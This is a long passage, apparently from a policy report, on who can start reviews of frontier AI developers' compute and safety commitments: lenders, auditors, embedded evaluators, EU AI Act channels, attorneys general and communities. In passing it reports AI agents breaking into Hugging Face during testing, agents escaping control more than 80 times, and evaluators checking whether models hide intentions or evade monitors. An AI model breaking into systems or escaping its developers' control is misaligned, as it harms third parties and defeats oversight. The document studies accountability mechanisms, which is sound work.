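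An OpenAI shareholder would have had a more direct route, because the records that Delaware lets shareholders inspect include directors' independence questionnaires and minutes of any board discussion of the contract. Those records might have shown whether the investors had disclosed their stakes and stayed out of the decision, and they might have shown that nothing was wrong.

### Do financiers make good initiators?

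Lenders, shareholders and donors have an advantage over outsiders in starting a review because they receive information that outsiders don't and the company needs their money. A lender that refuses the next $200 million gets a faster answer than a campaigner who writes a letter. Lenders are also likely to be more cautious than shareholders, because a successful gamble doesn't increase the interest they receive, while a failed one can wipe out the loan.

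But lenders want to be repaid, and a pause can threaten that. Take the data-centre company that earned $130 million against debt payments of $100 million. Suppose its main customer pauses a model, no longer needs a quarter of the capacity and doesn't renew that part of its contract. If running costs stay the same, earnings fall by at least $32.5 million, to $97.5 million or less, and the company can't cover its debt payments. Its lenders would therefore rather the customer kept training. CoreWeave's lenders face this risk in practice, because its August loan runs about two years longer than its customers' contracts.

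A take-or-pay contract reduces the conflict while it is in force, because the data-centre company's lenders can tolerate a pause as long as the developer stays solvent. The developer's own lenders don't have this protection, because the developer must keep paying during the pause.

Even a cautious lender considers only its own losses, which can be much smaller than the public's. If releasing a model carries a 1% chance of a disaster that would cost the public $500 billion and bankrupt the developer, the public's expected loss is $5 billion, while a lender owed $5 billion has an expected loss of at most $50 million. If a long pause would raise the chance of bankruptcy by more than one percentage point, the lender would be better off with the release.

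The best reply is that unsafe models are bad for business. A lender might prefer a short, planned delay to a sudden shutdown like that of Anthropic's two models in June 2026, and it could write safety conditions into its loans. Its existing loans may already cover some safety commitments, because loan agreements commonly require borrowers to obey the law, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. A developer that violates its framework might therefore also breach its loan agreement, though many agreements count only violations serious enough to affect the borrower's business.

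This argument is strongest for dangers that would soon hurt the company itself. It is much weaker for harms that appear years later or that nobody can trace to one model. For example, lenders whose loan ends in 2031 have little reason to worry about harms in 2040.

Lenders therefore seem well placed to start reviews of compute commitments, because they want to be repaid and so have reason to check construction, customers and cash. For model commitments they are more useful as observers and, like counterparties, should be free to take evidence to a neutral body. Shareholders should have the same freedom, but those with a stake in selling compute need watching. Amazon and Google each hold Anthropic shares worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, many thousands of times the threshold for a lawsuit, and both also earn money when Anthropic uses more of their capacity.

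Loan agreements could also set a lower threshold for requesting facts than for demanding repayment. In the five-lender example, the 10% lender could have the right to send in an independent engineer, while calling the loan would still require more than 50%. If a visit cost $200,000 and the lender had to pay whenever the engineer found nothing, it would have little reason to request a visit frivolously. The other lenders could still waive any breach the engineer found, but only after reading the findings.

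## What can auditors and outside evaluators set in motion?

Unlike an independent engineer who checks a data centre for its lenders, auditors and evaluators of AI models usually depend on the company they examine, because it chooses them, pays them or decides whether to let them in. But they see far more than other outsiders do, so they may be the first independent observers of a broken commitment. What they can do about it depends on their mandate, which sets what they may examine, who receives their findings and who can end the work.

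### Hired, required or invited

The simplest arrangement is for a developer to hire an auditor. Anthropic has named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for this work directly and is discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money. When a developer pays, the contract sets the scope, and the developer receives the findings and can normally end the work like any other service. Accenture also runs a joint business group with Anthropic, so it could lose more than the evaluation fee if it wrote a harsh report.

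A law can make audits compulsory. Charnock and colleagues note that Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law. The law sets the audit's minimum scope, and a developer that dismisses its auditor still needs an audit that year. But the developer chooses the auditor, so it can look for one it expects to be lenient.

Other evaluators come in by invitation. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI and each evaluator agree on the scope beforehand. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks. Apollo will publish two reports, but Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reports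 in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the evaluator's team and can choose which staff they speak to. OpenAI doesn't have to invite any evaluator back after the agreed period ends.

The four assessments examine how models behave and whether OpenAI's tests and monitors would catch misbehaviour. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. For example, Apollo might discover that a model hides its intentions without learning whether OpenAI had skipped a test it promised to run.

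### How a financial auditor can force a problem upwards

Financial auditors also work for the companies they examine, but Section 10A of the US Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1995, gives them a way to bypass uncooperative management. It applies to the auditors of public companies and has covered Anthropic's auditors since November.

Suppose the auditor of a listed developer finds that managers have illegally hidden $3 billion owed to a cloud supplier. Section 10A then works in five steps:

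1. The auditor determines whether an illegal act is likely to have occurred and how it could affect the accounts, including through fines or damages.
2. Unless the act is clearly inconsequential, the auditor tells the appropriate managers and makes sure that the audit committee, the directors who oversee the accounts, knows about it.
3. The auditor must report to the full board if the effect on the accounts is material (large enough to matter to investors), management and the board have not taken timely and appropriate action, and the auditor expects that failure to justify a non-standard audit opinion or a resignation.
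4. The company has one business day after the board receives this report to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It must also send the auditor a copy of the notice.
5. If the copy doesn't arrive in time, the auditor must send its own report to the SEC within one more business day, even if it resigns.

If the board received the report on a Monday, the company would have until Tuesday to notify the SEC. If the company did not, the auditor would have until Wednesday to do so.

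Section 10A lets the auditor take these steps without anyone's permission, so managers can't keep the problem from the board and the board can't keep it from the regulator. But the auditor can't fine the company or stop it from doing business, and the SEC doesn't have to open an investigation. The section also protects the auditor from private lawsuits over what the report contains, and lets the SEC seek penalties if the auditor wilfully fails to send it.

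Auditors seem to have used the last steps rarely. The Government Accountability Office, which examines federal programmes for Congress, counted 29 reports to the SEC between 1996 and May 2003, or about four a year, when the United States had thousands of public companies.

The count is old and hard to interpret. Boards may fix problems at step two or three because they know the SEC comes next, in which case the rule works without producing many reports. But step three also gives a reluctant auditor three reasons to conclude that it need not go further. Auditors may also miss a lot. In the fraud study by Dyck, Morse and Zingales, which covers nearly the same years, auditors accounted for only 10% of detections.

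Section 10A already helps with compute commitments, because what a listed developer owes its suppliers affects its accounts. It is much less useful for model commitments. A developer that breaks its own safety framework may violate California's SB 53, so a financial auditor who learned of the breach might have to tell the audit committee, though financial auditors don't normally look for skipped safety tests. But the maximum fine is $1 million per violation (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*), and Anthropic earned that much revenue about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Unless the breach also risked large lawsuits or the loss of customers, it probably wouldn't be material, and the auditor wouldn't have to report it beyond the audit committee.

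### What six companies promised the White House

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI) comes closer to an audit of safety promises. President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it on 29 September 2026.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of oversight. Each company should run controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, and an internal team should check that these controls work. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should then assess them. Finally, an independent committee of the board should receive everyone's reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

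The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies and the administration agreed on a timetable. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish, so a company could hire one on 31 December and hold the committee meeting a month later without an audit report.

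The companies choose and hire the auditors. Published accounts of the Accord don't mention a right for anyone else, including the government, to call for an audit, and they name only the board committee as a recipient of the findings. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the document is not legally binding, carries no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. Unlike Section 10A, the Accord would give the auditor nowhere else to take a bad finding if the committee ignored it.

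It is also unclear who counts as an independent auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the Accord doesn't set qualifications or rules on conflicts of interest, so a firm might assess controls it helped design. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would benefit from strict qualifications, but the Accord does lack these rules. OpenAI has already said that its embedded assessments support its commitments under the Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. It is unclear whether evaluators OpenAI invited for narrow research projects could also count as the auditor it promised to hire by the end of December.

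### Who decides what evaluators can publish

If an evaluator has no regulator to report to, it can only alert other people who might start a review by publishing. A developer that controls publication therefore has a lot of control over who else learns of a trigger.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon agreed that assessors should have editorial independence. But as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies worried that evaluators could take trade secrets to competitors. That fear is reasonable, but the information a company considers secret can include what readers need to judge a model's risks.

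Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed by 8 October. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before control their own conclusions and decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. The company being judged therefore decides when an evaluator has earned its independence. OpenAI said it didn't want approval over whole reports but would normally redact confidential information, as it did with METR's report.

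Evaluators have published their own minimum conditions in a letter signed by more than 200 researchers. They want control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. They also argue that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture does have such business.

Apollo's terms with OpenAI, which thezvi quotes, are a compromise. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for this just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

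Suppose an OpenAI engineer told Apollo that the company had switched off a safety monitor for a week, and Apollo couldn't find logs to prove it. If OpenAI refused to confirm the story, the public might learn only that Apollo couldn't use something an employee had said. That would be much weaker than a finding, but it could help an attorney general decide what to ask for in a subpoena.

### Four proposals for better audits

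Researchers have proposed several ways to strengthen outside audits. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) considers how an outsider could check whether a developer follows its own framework. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes broader audits that also compare a developer's practices with regulations and industry best practice. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to work inside companies continuously. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measures how much different resources help an auditor.

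| Proposal | Who commissions the work | What access the auditor gets | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homewood and colleagues | The developer, voluntarily | Anything from policies and organisation charts to code | Options from no delay to delaying certain actions until the developer complies |
| Brundage and colleagues | Mainly the developer, with pressure from government buyers | Model internals, training, compute allocation, records and staff | Full report to the board and executives, and sometimes to regulators |
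| Charnock and colleagues | The developer, on terms agreed in advance | The same as employees doing similar work | A public report and response, then escalation if needed |
| Goyal and colleagues | Not addressed | Depends on the question | Not addressed |

Where these proposals cover who commissions audits, they leave most of the commissioning to the developer. To limit the harm this could do, Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms that would stop developers from shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry. They also want a body to audit the auditors, with the power to revoke their accreditation. They suggest exploring other ways to pay auditors but don't settle on one.

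Reviews could also start without being commissioned each time. Under the plan by Brundage and colleagues, a new release or a serious incident would prompt a fresh review, and old findings would lapse once the facts behind them changed. Charnock and colleagues go further and recommend continuous access, with public reports at least every quarter. An evaluator with continuous access hardly needs the right to start a review, because one is already under way. One option Charnock and colleagues discuss is an unannounced assessment, which the evaluator could start at its own discretion.

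### How much access does an auditor need?

Brundage and colleagues define four assurance levels. The lowest is roughly the best of current practice, and auditors at that level rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The top two levels aren't yet feasible, so Brundage and colleagues propose that the leading developers reach the second level soon. Only the second level's description mentions access to records of how a developer divides its compute. An auditor could use those records to check, for example, a promise to spend a certain share of computing power on safety research.

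In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators employee-level access. The November pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). thezvi notes that the evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff would probably discuss whether to skip a test.

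Goyal and colleagues tested how much a view inside the model is worth. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, gave them different amounts of access, data and computing power, and compared their results on three tasks:

- When the task was to estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people, more queries and more computing power helped more than access to the model's internals.
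- In another task, a dishonest developer reported the model's answer to one query as its answer to a different one. Access to the internals was decisive for catching this.
- For detecting lies by four large language models, some access to the internals was crucial, but after that more access brought little benefit.

A developer that won't open up its model could therefore sometimes offer more queries instead, but this trade seems to work worst when the auditor suspects the developer of cheating. The results come from simulations, and the models in the first two tasks were tiny. The experiments also didn't cover logs, documents or interviews, which an auditor would need to find out whether a developer had skipped a test.

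### What should happen after a bad finding

Homewood and colleagues address most explicitly whether a bad finding should delay anything. Their versions of a review range from a minimal one, which delays nothing, to a comprehensive one, which delays certain actions until the developer complies in key areas. Under the most comprehensive version, a finding that the developer had skipped a required test could delay a release until the developer ran it. The auditor would have no veto, but its finding would have something like suspensive effect.

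Charnock and colleagues rely more on publicity. A senior employee would be accountable for the developer's response. The developer would publish which recommendations it intended to adopt and how, then report its progress periodically. As under Turner's plan, managers could still refuse recommendations, but their refusals would be public.

### Would more power make auditors less neutral?

If auditors could open a review whenever they liked, they would both choose whom to investigate and judge the evidence. An auditor who had started an expensive review might feel pressure to find something, and one who charged by the day would earn more by starting another. Employees would also probably confide in auditors less often if any conversation could set off a formal investigation. Homewood and colleagues cite research suggesting that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they hadn't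 shared with senior managers.

A duty to report avoids much of this because it is narrower than a power to investigate. Under Section 10A, an auditor that reaches the required conclusions has to report them. It can't offer to stay silent in return for another contract without breaking the law. Somebody else decides whether to open a review, so the auditor also has less reason to keep defending its suspicion.

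Even so, a duty needs a clear standard, and many safety frameworks don't provide one. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 of them against 65 criteria, and the median score was 18%. Most use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development. An auditor can report that a developer broke a promise to run a test every three months, but can't easily show that a developer failed to consider a pause.

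The threshold for reporting matters too. Goyal and colleagues note that the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not trigger mandatory reporting under SB 53, because the law defines a critical safety incident so narrowly. If an auditor's duty used the same definition, an auditor who saw the break-in would not have had to report it.

Auditors could also lose money by reporting a developer. Suppose an auditor makes $10 million a year in profit from a developer and expects to lose three years of that profit, or $30 million, if it reports the developer to the government. If there is only a 5% chance that anyone will find out it stayed silent, the penalty for silence would have to exceed $600 million to make reporting the cheaper choice. Few audit firms could pay that. It would be more practical to reduce what the auditor stands to lose, for instance by giving it a single fixed term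 that the developer can neither cut short nor renew.

A duty to report therefore seems better than a general power to open reviews, as long as the conditions for reporting are specific. The rules could require an auditor to report when a developer has no record of a test it promised, or when a serious finding remains unresolved after 30 days. The auditor would go first to the responsible manager, then to the board committee, and then, if the committee did nothing, to a named public body within one business day.

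The six companies could adopt such a rule without waiting for Congress by writing it into the contracts they are due to sign by 31 December. They would have to waive confidentiality for these reports in advance, because an auditor that reported to the government might otherwise be breaking its contract. The public body could still decide not to act on a report.

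## Which public authorities can open a review, and who can prompt them?

An auditor who reports a developer to a public body depends on that body to take the report seriously. Most authorities can open a review on their own motion, without a request. Many also accept complaints but can choose which ones to pursue. Occasionally the law requires an authority to respond, for example by deciding within two weeks whether to act.

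Under California's SB 53, the state's Office of Emergency Services must review reports of critical safety incidents from developers, but it can choose whether to review reports from members of the public. The state invites residents to report incidents, but they cannot require the office to review their reports.

### Complaints under the EU AI Act

The AI Act is the European Union's main law on AI, and the EU amended it in July 2026. The European Commission, the EU's executive, uses its AI Office to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. National authorities supervise most other AI products.

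Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, which checks products on sale. According to the amended text in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, the authority must take the complaint into account and handle it under its own procedures. The article doesn't oblige the authority to investigate, reply by a deadline or explain a refusal.

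The AI Office handles these complaints itself when the same company made both the product and its underlying model, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. But PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* points out that the Office's complaint form excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55. Those articles set out model developers' duties, including evaluating the most advanced models and reducing their risks.

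Complaints about those duties go through a separate channel under Article 89, which is open only to downstream providers, companies that build their own AI systems on someone else's model. Suppose a university researcher finds evidence that OpenAI skipped a required risk evaluation of the model behind ChatGPT. Neither channel is meant for her complaint. A small firm that sells a scheduling assistant built on the same model could file a complaint under Article 89, even if it knew much less about AI risk.

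The small firm might not want to complain, because it would be formally accusing a supplier it depends on. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) requires complainants to identify themselves, explain why they qualify and give reasons for their complaint. PPC Land notes that the accused developer can access the file when it defends itself, and that the Commission keeps the personal data for ten years after closing the case. Only people with a professional connection to a provider can report anonymously, through a separate whistleblower tool.

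The Commission promises to examine each complaint it receives and to tell complainants if they are ineligible or have complained to the wrong place, but it doesn't promise to investigate. It treats complaints as confidential, so outsiders may not know whether anyone has used the channel since the Commission published it on 31 July 2026.

### How a majority of 60 experts can raise an alert

The researcher might do better to persuade the AI Act's scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office. Under Article 90, the panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the Act's stricter rules on models with systemic risk.

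Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), panel members can prepare an alert at any time on their own initiative, but sending it takes a simple majority of all members, which is 31 if every seat is filled. Abstaining therefore has the same effect as voting against, as on the test-ban treaty's council. The panel's rules must also cover voting by "silence procedure", in which members who don't object by a deadline normally count as agreeing. If the panel used that method for alerts, abstaining by staying silent would help an alert pass.

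Once the alert is complete, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers or close the alert. It can ask for more information before it decides. The regulation doesn't require the Office to give reasons for closing an alert.

The panel can also ask the Commission to obtain documents from a developer for the panel's work. Only a third of the members (20 experts) need to support the request, and the AI Office must give the panel reasons if it refuses. It seems odd that the Office doesn't also have to give reasons when it dismisses a suspected danger.

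The Commission justifies the majority requirement by citing an alert's possible consequences for a developer. The concern is fair, because news of an alert could frighten customers and investors even if the Office closed it two weeks later. But alerts go through a secure channel, and the Office already screens them. If 25 of the 60 experts suspected a concrete danger, the Office should at least have to decide whether to look into it, and a threshold of 20 would ensure that it did.

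Panel members may also know things they can't tell each other. For example, Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, whose terms with OpenAI restrict what it can publish.

The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 to discuss models that had escaped their developers' control, among other subjects. The European Commission's page on the panel, last updated on 5 November, doesn't mention any alert. There may still have been one, since alerts aren't on the list of documents that the panel's secretariat has to publish.

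### What the Commission can do if it acts

The Commission can act without an alert. The AI Office can monitor developers on its own initiative, including whether they keep to approved codes of practice, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 89*. This means an official body that can open a review can also monitor some voluntary model commitments.

The Commission's powers become more intrusive from one article to the next:

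- Under Article 91, it can request documents and other information from a developer.
- Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can use this power when the documents aren't enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert.
- Under Article 93, it can require the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

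The Commission can fine a developer that ignores these demands up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion. The Commission must hear the developer before imposing a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

Each of these powers is optional. Even if all 60 experts voted for an alert, the AI Office would only have to decide whether to act. The panel can therefore require a decision but has no veto, and an alert doesn't pause the model's release while the Office considers it.

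### Who can enforce SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

In California, only the attorney general can sue a large developer for civil penalties under SB 53. A neighbour, customer or competitor who discovers that a developer has broken its published safety framework can report it but can't sue for those penalties. Employees can sue under the law over retaliation, but those cases concern how the company treated them, not whether it kept its safety commitments.

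New York's RAISE Act, which also regulates developers of frontier models, is due to take effect in January 2027. The state's attorney general will enforce it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Private parties will have no right to sue under it. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee developers.

Developers therefore don't face thousands of private lawsuits under either law, but a broken promise can go unpunished if one official in each state decides not to pursue it.

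| Route | Who can prompt it | What the authority has to do |
|---|---|---|
| EU complaint about an AI product (Article 85) | Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach | Take it into account |
| EU complaint about a model (Article 89) | A company that builds on the model | Examine it |
| EU scientific panel alert (Article 90) | A majority of the panel | Decide within two weeks whether to act |
| SB 53 incident report | A developer | Review it |
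| SB 53 incident report | A member of the public | Nothing, though it may review it |
| Lawsuit for penalties under SB 53 or the RAISE Act | Anyone can write to the attorney general | Nothing |

### What ten states want from OpenAI

Attorneys general also enforce much older laws, and ten of them used those laws to sue OpenAI between June and November 2026. In these cases the attorney general starts the review, and a court examines the evidence and decides what should happen.

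| State | Filed | Main allegation | Main demand about future models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 1 June | OpenAI misled users, including children, about ChatGPT's dangers | No new models without independent safeguards and approval |
| Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia | 14 October | ChatGPT harmed users, and OpenAI misled them about its safety | No self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that they are aligned with human values |
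| California | 16 November | OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards | Monitoring systems and secure test environments |

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, after prosecutors read ChatGPT's conversations with the man accused of a fatal shooting at Florida State University in 2025. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges deceptive marketing, negligence, defective design and unlawful collection of children's data. It seeks damages and up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of the state's consumer law.

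Florida added its demand about new models in September, in a request for a temporary injunction, a court order that applies while the case runs. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) reports that the request cited the Hugging Face break-in and comments by AI executives that governments needed to intervene. The request would restrict OpenAI only if the judge granted it, and the judge had not ruled by mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Three days before the filing, OpenAI had said it was pausing training of its most capable models until it had more safeguards.

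The eight states that sued in October each filed in their own courts. They allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, encouraged self-harm and helped users plan violence (Report, *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users*, 2026), and they want financial penalties and damages. Kansas's attorney general said the states would not "hold our breath" for federal legislation (Free Press Journal, *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*).

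California's case concerns how OpenAI tests models rather than how ChatGPT talks to people. The state claims that OpenAI broke its Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community at large. It also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

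The complaint also disclosed that OpenAI had told the attorney general's office it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). METR's invited investigation couldn't have shown this because it covered one incident. The count is OpenAI's own, and not every incident was an attack on another company.

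California asks for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties would total $400,000. Counting violations another way, such as by the number of people OpenAI misled, might produce a much larger sum. But an order to change how OpenAI tests its models could easily matter more than the penalties.

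### Why a state doesn't have to show that it was hurt

A private plaintiff usually has to show that they were harmed themselves before a court will consider whether the defendant broke the law. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, for example, the plaintiff must have lost money or property. Someone suing over a public nuisance generally has to show a different kind of harm from everyone else's. Hugging Face could probably meet these tests, but most people who worry about another break-in couldn't.

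The attorney general doesn't have to meet those requirements, because the state sues to enforce the law for everyone rather than to recover its own losses. Florida's complaint says that its attorney general can bring claims as the public interest requires and has wide discretion to decide what that means. Florida's consumer law does require a finding that a lawsuit serves the public interest, but the attorney general's own office makes that finding.

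This advantage applies only to standing. California still has to prove that OpenAI broke the law, and OpenAI can still win by showing that its safeguards were reasonable or that its public statements were accurate. No court had ruled on California's allegations when IBTimes UK reported the case.

### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

Two attorneys general had already reviewed OpenAI before any of these lawsuits. In October 2024, Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review after seeing news that OpenAI planned to restructure, without needing anyone to file a complaint. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

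OpenAI had first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of its business. After Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed it to change the plan, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control of a new public benefit corporation. Both attorneys general cleared the restructuring in October 2025, subject to conditions. The most important for model commitments are:

- The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
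- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair doesn't serve on the company's board but can attend its meetings and see the information its directors receive.
- Within a year, at least one more director must serve only on the nonprofit's board.

The committee can therefore stop a release, while the attorneys general supervise less directly. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI's nonprofit must give 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control of the company, a change to its mission, a weakening of the nonprofit's special shares (including its power to appoint directors), or a move of either headquarters out of California. The attorney general can demand information about the proposed change and hire experts at the nonprofit's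 expense. An incomplete notice doesn't start the 21-day period.

The memorandum doesn't require the attorney general's consent to these changes, though he could go to court if he thought one was unlawful. It also doesn't require OpenAI to notify him when it releases a model, skips a test or loses control of an agent. He could raise such problems at his quarterly meetings with the company's senior staff or send a subpoena, as he did in October.

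California's attorney general protects charitable assets, so his supervision could extend to compute commitments such as the Cerebras deal, which the EyesOnOpenAI coalition asked him to investigate. By contrast, the AI Act and SB 53 give authorities little reason to ask whether a developer can afford its computing contracts.

Outsiders have found possible problems with the restructuring conditions but can't enforce them. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring, reported in September that OpenAI had not yet named the second nonprofit-only director, about a month before the deadline. It also found no public evidence that the safety committee had its own staff. But the committee's chair had testified that the committee formally requested delays to models twice and met no resistance.

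The campaign couldn't establish whether the committee knew about the warning signs before the Hugging Face break-in. An attorney general could ask, but the memorandum gives the campaign no right to make him do so, because it applies only to its two parties. A member of the EyesOnOpenAI coalition quoted by the Economic Security Project has likewise urged Bonta to revisit the agreement before OpenAI sells shares to the public, but Bonta doesn't have to.

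### Who could start a review under three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have made three proposals to create a federal regulator for frontier AI in the Commerce Department. None was law at the start of December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes differences among them that affect how a review would begin.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, so a developer would start a review by seeking that approval. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could investigate a problem before anyone outside knew about it. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set up evaluations but no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator would presumably have more say over what to examine and when.

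MONITOR's approach would make a review hardest to avoid, since the developer couldn't release the model without one. But it would do less about problems that arise before anyone seeks approval. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal testing, and evaluators inside the company would have had a better chance of noticing the break-in.

### Should only public authorities be able to start a review?

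Public authorities are accountable for how they use their powers. Voters elect all ten attorneys general who sued OpenAI, and courts can overturn the Commission's fines. A competitor or campaign group that demands a pointless review may face no similar consequence. Authorities can also compel evidence while keeping trade secrets confidential, and they can act on a danger before it injures anyone.

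A single authority could also apply one standard to every developer. In their lawsuits, the states instead ask ten courts to impose three different conditions on one company. OpenAI could build the monitoring systems that California wants and still need outside approval under a Florida order, while its competitors faced neither requirement. One advantage of the states' overlapping powers is that a developer can't avoid scrutiny by winning over a single official.

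The main practical argument for wider access is that public authorities have limited capacity. Delaware took more than a year to review one restructuring, with help from outside lawyers and a financial adviser. California sued four months after the Hugging Face break-in ended. That is fast for a lawsuit, but a long time in an industry where a developer can earn most of its revenue from models less than six months old. An authority with a few dozen cases may never get to a credible complaint about a smaller developer.

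Political and economic pressure can also affect what an authority chooses to examine. California's memorandum with OpenAI praises the company's jobs and its contribution of more than $1 billion a year to the state's economy, and includes a commitment to keep its headquarters there. An official who wants a company to stay may hesitate to take tough action against it. California still sued a year later, but a state with fewer large employers might find that harder.

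Officials may also gain from suing an unpopular company. That doesn't make their allegations wrong, but it might draw them towards cases that voters already know about, such as a shooting, and away from cases that are much harder to explain, such as a missing evaluation report.

Authorities could owe an answer to more people while remaining the only ones who can demand documents or stop a model. The EU could let anyone with specific evidence complain about a model developer, not only companies that build on its models. If 2,000 people complained in a year and an official spent half an hour on each complaint, first checks would take 1,000 hours, or about six months of one person's work.

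The AI Office should also have to explain why it closes a panel alert, at least to the panel. The explanation would show the experts whether the Office had evidence they lacked. It could stay confidential if it revealed a security weakness.

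## When should affected communities and public-interest groups be able to start a review?

Regulators often don't have to act on a letter from someone who lives beside a polluting data centre, so some laws and complaint systems let affected people, or groups acting for them, start a review without waiting for an official. This works fairly well for a data centre's neighbours, but it is much harder to arrange for the risks of an AI model because almost anyone could claim to be affected.

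### Why model risks are hard for standing rules

Harm from a data centre usually occurs in a particular place. Residents of Southaven, Mississippi, are suing SpaceX's AI unit over "inescapable and pervasive" noise, according to Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Removing Gas Turbines from Mississippi Data Center* (2026). A resident can measure the noise in her bedroom, and a court can easily distinguish her from someone who lives too far away to hear it.

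Higher power bills affect more people, but each of them can still point to a bill as evidence. In November, *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* (Harress, 2026) reported that the utility Entergy had backed away from promises that its customers wouldn't pay for the power infrastructure of a huge project in Louisiana. If a million customers had to cover $500 million over ten years, each would pay $50 a year. Few people would hire a lawyer over that, so a consumer group would probably have to act for them.

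A model that could help someone release a pathogen puts nearly everyone at risk, including people who have never used it. If being at risk were enough for standing, almost anyone could start a review, but almost nobody would qualify if people had to show that they face more danger than everyone else.

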